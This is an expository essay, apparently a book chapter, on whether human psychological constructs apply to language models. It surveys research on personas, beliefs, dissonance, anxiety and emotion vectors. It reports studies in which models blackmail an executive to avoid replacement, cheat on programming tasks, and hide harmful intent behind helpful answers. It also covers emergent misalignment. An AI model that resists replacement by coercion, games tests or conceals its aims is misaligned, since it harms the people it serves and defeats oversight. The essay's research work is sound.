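Some assistants describe themselves as having human bodies. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These statements are false, but they are the kind of thing a human might say.

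### Representations shared with characters in text

Similar behaviour could have different causes, so Marks and colleagues also cite research on what happens inside models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the output changes.

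Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. One pattern of internal activity was stronger in these versions, and adjusting it increased or reduced the misconduct. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This suggests that the narrow training had strengthened a character type the model had already learned.

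*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) examined when such patterns form. It compared the activations of OLMo-3, an open model, when the model wrote about characters with and without each of four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable patterns appeared after as little as 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Adding these early patterns to the finished assistant's activations made its answers show more of the corresponding trait. Later pretraining refined the patterns, which already existed before post-training began.

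Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models.

If the Assistant comes from pretraining, a base model should also recognise text by different versions of the Assistant. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this with a post-trained version of Olmo 3. Hidden instructions gave the model a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully. The model answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change, and Amram discarded any answers that looked suspicious.

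He then had the base model calculate how probable each remaining answer was after each of two introductions, one describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and one neutral. Using sets of 30 answers, this comparison ranked a set from the secretly harmful version above an ordinary set 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 and the post-trained model directly which instructions lay behind the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 48% and the post-trained model scored 36%.

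A base model can therefore associate a hidden motive with the traces it leaves in ordinary-looking advice. But in number sequences, the method could not distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

A model's ability to play a character is not enough to make the Assistant behave like it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to give a particular persona desirable values during pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the models appeared only after post-training, as one would expect if post-training brings out a character already formed in pretraining.

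Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from activations may be biased. Patterns that come from human text may be the easiest for human researchers to find and name, so researchers may miss alien ones. Researchers have found a few patterns that exist only in post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one study. Some relate to refusing requests or to answering questions about the model's own emotions.

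### Testing a theory of beliefs

Emergent misalignment is easier to explain by character after the fact than to predict. A harder test is to use a theory of human psychology to predict the effects of training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy.

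In Beck's theory, a person's core belief about themselves influences many parts of their mental life. Someone who believes they are incapable may notice their failures more, blame themselves for setbacks and avoid difficult tasks. Wu and colleagues chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites (worthy, lovable or capable). They trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on each belief separately.

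The training data for each belief consisted of about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction answered a question like "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote them, and software rejected any that named the belief.

Wu and colleagues then tested the models on 96 situations with six possible replies each, one for each belief. They treated the reply with the highest average log probability per token as the model's choice. The main analysis used 60 situations on topics the training had not covered, including general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, memory and explanations of events.

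Before training, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance with six options. After training, they chose the trained belief's reply between 31% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect.

A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies could explain only some of the increase. If only the tone had changed, replies matching the trained belief would have made up a third of the choices with the right tone, but they made up 46% to 52%. The exception was "unlovable", where training increased the choice of "worthless" replies even more than "unlovable" ones. The clinicians who reviewed the test also confused these two most often.

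The training affected other tasks too. Models trained on reactions that stem from believing oneself incapable answered "I don't know" more often than models trained on reactions that stem from believing oneself capable. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, because the first group gave that answer 2.7 to 5.6 times as often even on questions that both groups got right when it wasn't an option. Models trained on reactions that stem from believing oneself worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. Both predictions held in all five sets of trained models that the researchers checked.

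Other predictions failed. Models trained on being unlovable showed no clearly distinct behaviour, and several measures followed only the general tone. One measure moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. The models also expressed their beliefs largely regardless of the situation, whereas in Beck's account a belief about competence should matter most when competence is at stake.

Wu and colleagues also gave a shorter version of the test to 515 Chinese adults. People who chose one kind of negative reply were almost as likely to choose the other kinds elsewhere in the test as to choose the same kind again, so the trained models followed Beck's distinctions more closely than these people did. The comparison is not quite fair, because each model had trained on a single belief, while a person may hold several. Also, only 55 of the respondents scored above the usual cut-off for depression.

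The results are also neat for the simpler reason that GPT-4o wrote the reactions from descriptions of the beliefs, and it has probably learned a good deal about cognitive therapy. The experiment shows that a psychological theory can predict how training on such text will generalise, but it is weaker evidence that the trained model has acquired the kind of belief a patient has.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

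Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which dates from the 1950s. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and often change the attitude to fit. In the usual experiment, participants write an essay against their own view. Those who think they chose to write it should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter.

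Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write favourable or critical essays about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about a statistical distribution. The model then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, after an instruction to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge. In the second study, which had 900 runs, some prompts ordered a particular essay. The others told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to the researchers. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations:

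| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Critical | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and critical essays was 1.76 when the researchers gave an order and 2.32 when they offered a choice, about a third larger. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference to a machine. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a functional counterpart of a human self, but left open whether the mechanism resembles the human one. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that they confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

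About three quarters of the gap was present even without a choice. A language model's output depends on all the text in front of it, so praise for Putin may raise its rating of him even without dissonance. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, but argue that it would not explain the effect of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study in three ways. The ratings moved towards the essay both when GPT-4o wrote it and when the user's message supplied it, so the basic effect does not require the model to have written anything. They did not repeat the test of choice, which produced the more interesting result, but they argue that the words offering a choice are also part of the text, and that small changes in a prompt often affect a model for reasons unrelated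 to a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they never attributed sentience to GPT-4o, and that new data invalidate the critique's evidence.

The evidence from humans is also uncertain. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). Students who did so became more favourable to the increase than those who wrote a neutral essay, but being given a choice about writing the essay did not make their attitudes change more.

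GPT-4o was therefore sensitive to choice in the way textbooks describe, while the people in this large replication were not. This difference makes the GPT-4o result poor evidence that the model shares a robust feature of human psychology. It does not prove that GPT-4o learned the effect from textbooks, because the topics and procedures differ.

### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues don't think the present evidence settles how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model could be like a simulator with no goals of its own, so understanding the character would be enough to explain the behaviour. At the other, the model could have goals unlike any human's and play the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals.

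One of their experiments counts against the purest simulator view. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, assign Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer or one it tends to avoid. The model then completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed. In one case, it gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the other 1%, whereas the base model usually put both near 50%. The Assistant's preferences thus affected words that were supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

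Models also make mistakes that no ordinary person would make. Claude Haiku 4.5 once denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then immediately confirmed it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to portray a coherent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because few observations can count against it if human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is treated as a failed performance. Predictions made in advance, such as those of Amram and of Wu and colleagues, are therefore more informative.

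Heavier reinforcement learning may also weaken the account. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning without any human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from human characters. Marks and colleagues think it is currently easier for language models to reuse the characters they already have. They expect this to become less certain as post-training grows, particularly for tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

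They report no intuitive sense that their account became less useful in 2025, when post-training expanded considerably. But as an earlier section showed, post-trained models predict human choices slightly less well than their base models, and this gap has widened over successive generations of Qwen. Both can be true, because an assistant could have a coherent, human-like character and still make choices that few experimental participants would make.

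The Assistant is also an AI, and the pretraining data contains many stories about AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with part of a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. This goal comes from a well-known scenario about AI taking over the world, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. Knowing science fiction and how people write about existing chatbots may therefore be as useful for predicting an assistant's behavior as knowing psychology.

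### Psychology as people write it

This transfer depends on text, and text describes people as writers see them. Novelists give characters clearer motives than most people have. Textbooks present famous experiments as settled, and stereotypes are often easier to find than accurate descriptions. A model could learn these distortions as thoroughly as it learns how people really behave, so it may follow the popular idea where that differs from measured behaviour.

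*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much a famous description can matter. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, actors all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose gave three models a text version, described either as a routine task or as a replication of Asch's experiment.

When the prompt presented line matching as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never conformed. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed 83% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it. When the prompt named the experiment but the task was an unfamiliar one, matching symbols instead of lines, it conformed 39% of the time. Two Llama models hardly conformed under any of these conditions.

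The name may have worked as an instruction to conform, so the experiment doesn't prove that gpt-oss-120B was recalling Asch's results. Models also don't automatically display every bias described in their training data. The same model showed no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because one has already invested in it, although textbooks often cover this effect too. Information about how people supposedly behave lets a model imitate them, but the prompt and post-training influence whether it does.

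As the toy corpus of groups A and B showed, unequal proportions distort predictions much more when the author's group is unknown than when the text makes it clear. To simulate an anxious person, a model therefore needs enough good examples of anxious people, but their share of the corpus doesn't have to match their share of the population.

The persona selection model requires training data to include a wide range of characters, but not in proportion to their numbers in the population. Post-training has to find only one suitable character for the Assistant, and text contains many helpful, knowledgeable professionals. Lu and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that a model's internal representation of the Assistant was close to its representations of such professionals. A corpus that badly misrepresents public opinion could still contain enough to build an assistant whose behaviour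 psychology helps to predict.

However, the training data can also fail to cover some kinds of people. The poor results of silicon samples suggest that models have only crude versions of many kinds of people, or that short descriptions don't bring out better ones. Some kinds of people have written almost nothing online, and the corpus may contain them only as outsiders imagine them. The human psychology that carries over to models is therefore likely to be that of well-documented, literate societies. A theory that describes American office workers may predict the Assistant fairly well, but the corpus would contain much less text that reflects a theory based on the Tsimane, whose personalities do not fit the Big Five.

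## How can one test whether a human construct applies to a model?

Questionnaires designed for humans often work poorly on language models, although the persona account suggests that other parts of human psychology carry over. Testing whether a particular construct applies to a model therefore requires a better method than scoring its answers to a questionnaire. Researchers disagree about how much of the human test, and of the concept behind it, to keep.

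### The case for dropping human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares personality tests for models to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead. The paper calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measurement of a human trait before anyone has validated the test on models.

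One problem is that designers calibrate a test on a particular population. The statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of .60 on open-mindedness in people, but the loading was only .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the loading), but only 6% in GPT-4's.

A human construct may not transfer to a model even if the factor loadings match. The Big Five summarise how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another, and models may differ from one another in other ways. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust may be meaningless for models, while some traits that matter in models may have no human counterpart.

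They also object to tests that a theory can hardly fail. Suppose a model answers 4 to every statement on a five-point scale, and half of the statements are reverse-scored. Its average score will be 3. In one human sample, the averages for the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would appear to have a normal human personality even though its answers don't depend on the content of the statements.

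Sühr and colleagues use a strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. Showing this can take a long time. In the 1970s, psychologists proposed that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to support the distinction. Researchers who study models have one advantage because they can change a model's parameters, training data or prompt and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts.

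Tests designed for AI would have problems too. Calibrating one requires a representative sample of models, and it is unclear what would count as representative. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few pretrained ones. New models may also appear before researchers finish validating a test on the old ones.

### Seven requirements for a human test

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, start from the professional standards for testing people and adapt them to models. They propose seven requirements:

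- The test gives stable results, including when researchers reword it.
- Evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct.
- The format suits the model, so a text model receives a written test.
- The model's training data does not contain the test.
- Researchers validate the test separately for every model they compare.
- They also validate any translation.
- They publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

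Löhn and colleagues applied these requirements to 25 studies from 2022 and 2023, which used 34 tests of 12 constructs. None met all seven, even though any evidence of success earned the highest mark. Only two were fully transparent, mainly because most of the others used commercial models that their developers could change or withdraw.

Some of the requirements are hard to meet together. Nine of the studies changed the test so that the model would not recognise it, but a changed test needs new evidence of validity, and only one study provided any. Similarly, researchers can get repeatable answers by making the model always output its most probable word, but this setting shows only a small part of what the model does.

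Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing models' scores with people's for now, and recommend redefining constructs for models. Their requirements are useful even to someone who rejects that advice, because each identifies a specific way a test can fail.

### More evidence for bigger claims

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes four kinds of claim. The table applies them to anxiety:

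| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A model can label anxious posts written by people | Accurate labels that survive changes to the prompt |
| Behavioural characterisation | A model shows anxiety-like behaviour after reading about a threat | A valid measure of that behaviour and a controlled experiment |
| Human simulation | A model responds as anxious people do | All of the above, plus a match with human data that persists when the task changes |
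| Cognitive modelling | A model's processing helps explain human anxiety | All of the above, plus evidence that the internal processes correspond |

A company that sorts messages for a crisis line needs only the first row, because its model has to recognize anxiety in the messages, whether or not the model itself can be anxious.

Lin argues that any claim about the model itself requires a score that measures the construct and an experiment that shows what caused the score to change. Unreliable scores limit what an experiment can find. If a test has a reliability of .40, its correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of .40, or about .63, however strong the real relationship is.

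Finding the cause of a model's response is difficult because the model may infer more from a prompt than the researcher intended. Lin cites an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model simulated decisions about whether to buy a product. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were higher too. As a result, simulated demand at first rose with the price. Similarly, a prompt about a threat could lead a model to infer that it is in a horror story.

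### Using human concepts to design new tests

Lin recommends studying models with "computational analogs" of human concepts, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that the mechanism is human. An analog of anxiety might combine negative language, more expressions of uncertainty, and hesitation in responding. Researchers would then have to show that these occur together and have the expected effects.

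Several studies that Lin reviews support this approach. Ye and colleagues (2025) measured values from text that models wrote freely rather than from questionnaire answers, and largely recovered the structure that Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values predicts. Lee and colleagues (2025) added detailed scenarios to personality statements, and agreeable answers were then associated with low scores on dark traits, as the theory predicts. Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted a word-association test, and its scores correlated at more than .85 with the sentiment of the models' text.

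In each case, the researchers took the concept and the prediction from human psychology but changed the measurement. This is compatible with much of what Sühr and colleagues recommend, since they expect some traits of models to overlap with human ones. Starting from a human concept lets researchers use existing theory to make predictions before they see the data, but they may then look only for traits that people have. It is therefore sensible to treat a human construct as a hypothesis about a model and to test each part of it separately.

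### The parts of anxiety

In people, "anxiety" covers several things that usually occur together. An anxious person talks about what might go wrong, sees threats in ambiguous events and makes more cautious choices. Their heart races, and the worry may last for hours. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a persistent self and a body that a threat can affect. Researchers have not established that current language models have any of these.

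| Part of human anxiety | Could a text model share it? |
|---|---|
| Worried language | Yes, because the training corpus contains many examples |
| Seeing threats in ambiguous events | Yes, and its replies would show this |
| Different choices after a threat | Yes, in any task that it can do through text |
| Worry that outlasts its cause | Perhaps within a conversation, where the model can still use the earlier text |
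| Fear for one's own future | Only if it has something like a continuing life |
| A racing heart and sweaty palms | No, although it can describe them |
| A feeling of dread | Tests of behaviour cannot settle this |

### An early anxiety experiment

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave 12 models a clinical questionnaire with 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems." The models are all obsolete now, but the experiment shows what a careful questionnaire study can and cannot establish.

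The researchers first checked reliability by presenting the four answer options in all 24 possible orders and rewording every statement. Six models passed, including GPT-4 and Claude 1. The standard was lenient, since a model could pass even if its average score had a standard deviation of 0.6 across orders on a four-point scale. Reliability in one version of a model doesn't guarantee reliability in the next. Claude 2 failed because its answers to the original and reworded statements had a correlation of only .11, compared with .70 for Claude 1.

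Coda-Forno and colleagues then placed a short text before each statement. In the anxious texts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described things that made them anxious, while the neutral texts gave facts, such as who invented the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

This shows little more than that the models used the text they were given. Many of the anxious texts were first-person accounts of public speaking that described pounding hearts and sweaty palms, and the questionnaire covers bodily symptoms as well as worried thoughts. A model that kept writing as the same character would get a high score. The researchers also averaged the responses to all 21 statements, so each score combined worries that a text model could express with symptoms that it could not have.

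Checking for an effect on a different task was a better test. The models answered ambiguous benchmark questions, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone app. The right answer was that the text did not give enough information. Higher anxiety scores went with more biased answers in four of the six models. GPT-4 was one of the exceptions, but its training data had included the benchmark.

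However, neutral text had a similar effect. With the anxiety score held constant, anxious text multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 compared with no text, and neutral text multiplied them by about 2.0. The anxiety score had a small additional effect. The scoring also counted choosing either person as biased, even if the model chose the grandson, so it measured the models' willingness to guess as well as their prejudice.

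### Emotion patterns inside a model

Newer research looks for emotions in a model's activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote roughly 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, without naming it. The researchers averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and called the results emotion vectors.

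The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a cheerful user says a dose of Tylenol has taken all their pain away and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 made the "terrified" vector more active, although the rest of the prompt was unchanged and the user still sounded happy.

Sofroniew and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the vectors to see whether the model's choices would change. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often it resorted to blackmail:

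| Change to the activations | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The desperate vector also increased cheating on impossible programming tasks, from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 70% at the highest. In one such case the model cheated but its writing showed no visible sign of desperation, so the vector can change the model's behaviour without making its language more emotional.

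Weakening the "nervous" vector, the one closest to anxiety, increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. This pattern fits the human idea that nervousness makes people cautious and desperation makes them reckless, but a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant cannot explain it.

The experiment provides no evidence of a lasting mood. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and they work the same way for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a character's hidden emotion throughout a dialogue. It did much better than chance on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

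### Concept or emotion?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that these vectors are emotions. They argue that an emotion has two functions, interpreting a situation and then reorganising how a person processes information, for example by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and preparing for action. These changes last for a while and then fade. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude partly performs the first function, but that its vectors influence the output in the same way as any other information in the prompt.

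They do not require a body for emotion. They accept a frightened crowd's narrowed attention and faster decisions as a collective emotion, although the crowd has no single body. A model could qualify in the same way if a threat produced lasting changes in its attention, processing speed and responses.

One of their arguments is weaker. They say human emotions do not have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of the word "fear" than like an emotion. But Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over many stories to get each vector, which would produce a single pattern even if the individual cases varied a lot.

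The disagreement about persistence is harder to resolve. Sofroniew and colleagues reply in effect that a model does not need to stay in an emotional state, because it can look back at the earlier text when needed. Repeatedly retrieving information about a threat might look the same from the outside as remaining worried about it. The steering experiments cannot distinguish the two, because the researchers kept the vector active throughout the task.

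### Results for and against anxiety

These studies suggest a more demanding test. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to delete a customer's old files. Before deciding, it reads a threatening, sad or neutral text. The texts are all the same length and unrelated to the files. The researchers write down their predictions in advance, then record whether the assistant checks for a backup or asks for permission.

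| Test | Result for an anxiety-like state | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the three texts | The threat makes the model more cautious than the other texts do | All three have about the same effect |
| Describe the threat in unfamiliar words | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| Change the subject before the decision | The caution continues, then fades | The caution stops as soon as the subject changes |
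| Weaken the "nervous" vector | The threat has less effect | The threat has the same effect |
| Strengthen the vector without a threat | The model makes more cautious choices | Only its language becomes more worried |

No single row would be enough. A model could be cautious after a threat because it concluded that the user was in danger, which would be good reasoning rather than anxiety. The last three rows help rule out this explanation, especially if the threat was clearly fictional.

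Passing every test would support a claim that a model was in a temporary state of anxiety. Calling anxiety a trait of the model would require evidence that it was more cautious than other models across many situations and that a score predicted this caution. Neither result would show that the model felt anything.

### Separating the corpus from post-training

If a model did behave anxiously, the cause could be its corpus, its post-training or both. Coda-Forno and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 and Falcon-40B-instruct, the two models without reinforcement learning from human feedback, had the highest anxiety scores (3.14 and 3.21 out of 4). They suggested that such feedback reduces anxiety-like answers. But these two models also differed from the others in corpora, size and developers.

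Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version removes most of these differences. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion vectors in both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before the assistant's reply. The two patterns correlated at .83 for neutral prompts and .67 for emotionally challenging ones, so much of the emotional pattern was already present in the base model. Post-training made it more subdued, with gloomy and reflective emotions becoming more active and playful and spiteful ones less active.

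This comparison cannot show which parts of the corpus mattered, because both versions were trained on the same corpus. To find that out, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another had most of its discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which described AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

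The base models then chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first group of scenarios below, but the researchers wrote none for the second group:

| Corpus | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
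| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that extended to scenarios they did not cover. The bad documents had little effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the others. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the model trained on bad documents may have had no preference. The error bars reflect different wordings of the prompt, so they do not measure how much two models trained on the same corpus would differ.

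Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text then made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good documents. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 in the base models, so post-training reduced the influence of the corpus but did not remove it.

The experiment varied what the text said about AI rather than who wrote it, so it does not measure the effect of unrepresentative authors. Researchers could measure that effect with the same design by keeping the topics and amount of text constant, varying the authors' countries or ages, and giving each model the same post-training and anxiety tests. If differences appeared in the base models and remained after post-training, the corpus would be the likely cause. If they appeared only after post-training, the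 corpus would have affected how post-training worked.

Such experiments take a lot of computation, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip. But they got most of the benefit of the good documents by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training. Other researchers could therefore start from one shared model and vary only the final part of its corpus.

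### Which constructs are most likely to transfer?

Regularities of language use seem most likely to transfer to a model, followed by judgements that people often describe in text, then stable traits, and finally states tied to the body. This order is inferred from the available evidence, not from an experiment that compared all four groups.

Regularities of language use come first because the corpus contains the behaviour itself. Worried people choose certain words, and pretraining directly optimizes a model to predict those words. The match between models and people is still imperfect, as the comparisons with human reading times showed.

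Text also contains many judgements about blame, danger and fairness, often with people's reasons. A model can learn these judgements well for familiar cases and for the kinds of people who write about them. But it may follow the usual wording instead of the situation described, as in the scenario about the elder's beard. Post-training can also replace a common human judgement with the answer the developers prefer.

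Stable traits are less likely to transfer because they require consistency across situations, while a model can play many characters. Post-training may give the assistant a fairly steady character, but questionnaires designed for humans have been poor at predicting how it differs from other assistants. Traits defined from models' behaviour may predict these differences better than the Big Five.

States tied to the body are the least likely to apply to a model. A model can learn that hunger makes people irritable and write a convincing hungry character, but it has no need for food that grows over the day and changes its priorities. This could change if developers connected a model to a robot and continuously fed it readings of damage and battery charge. Researchers could then test whether a low battery changed the model's choices in unrelated tasks, and whether charging the battery reversed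 the effect.
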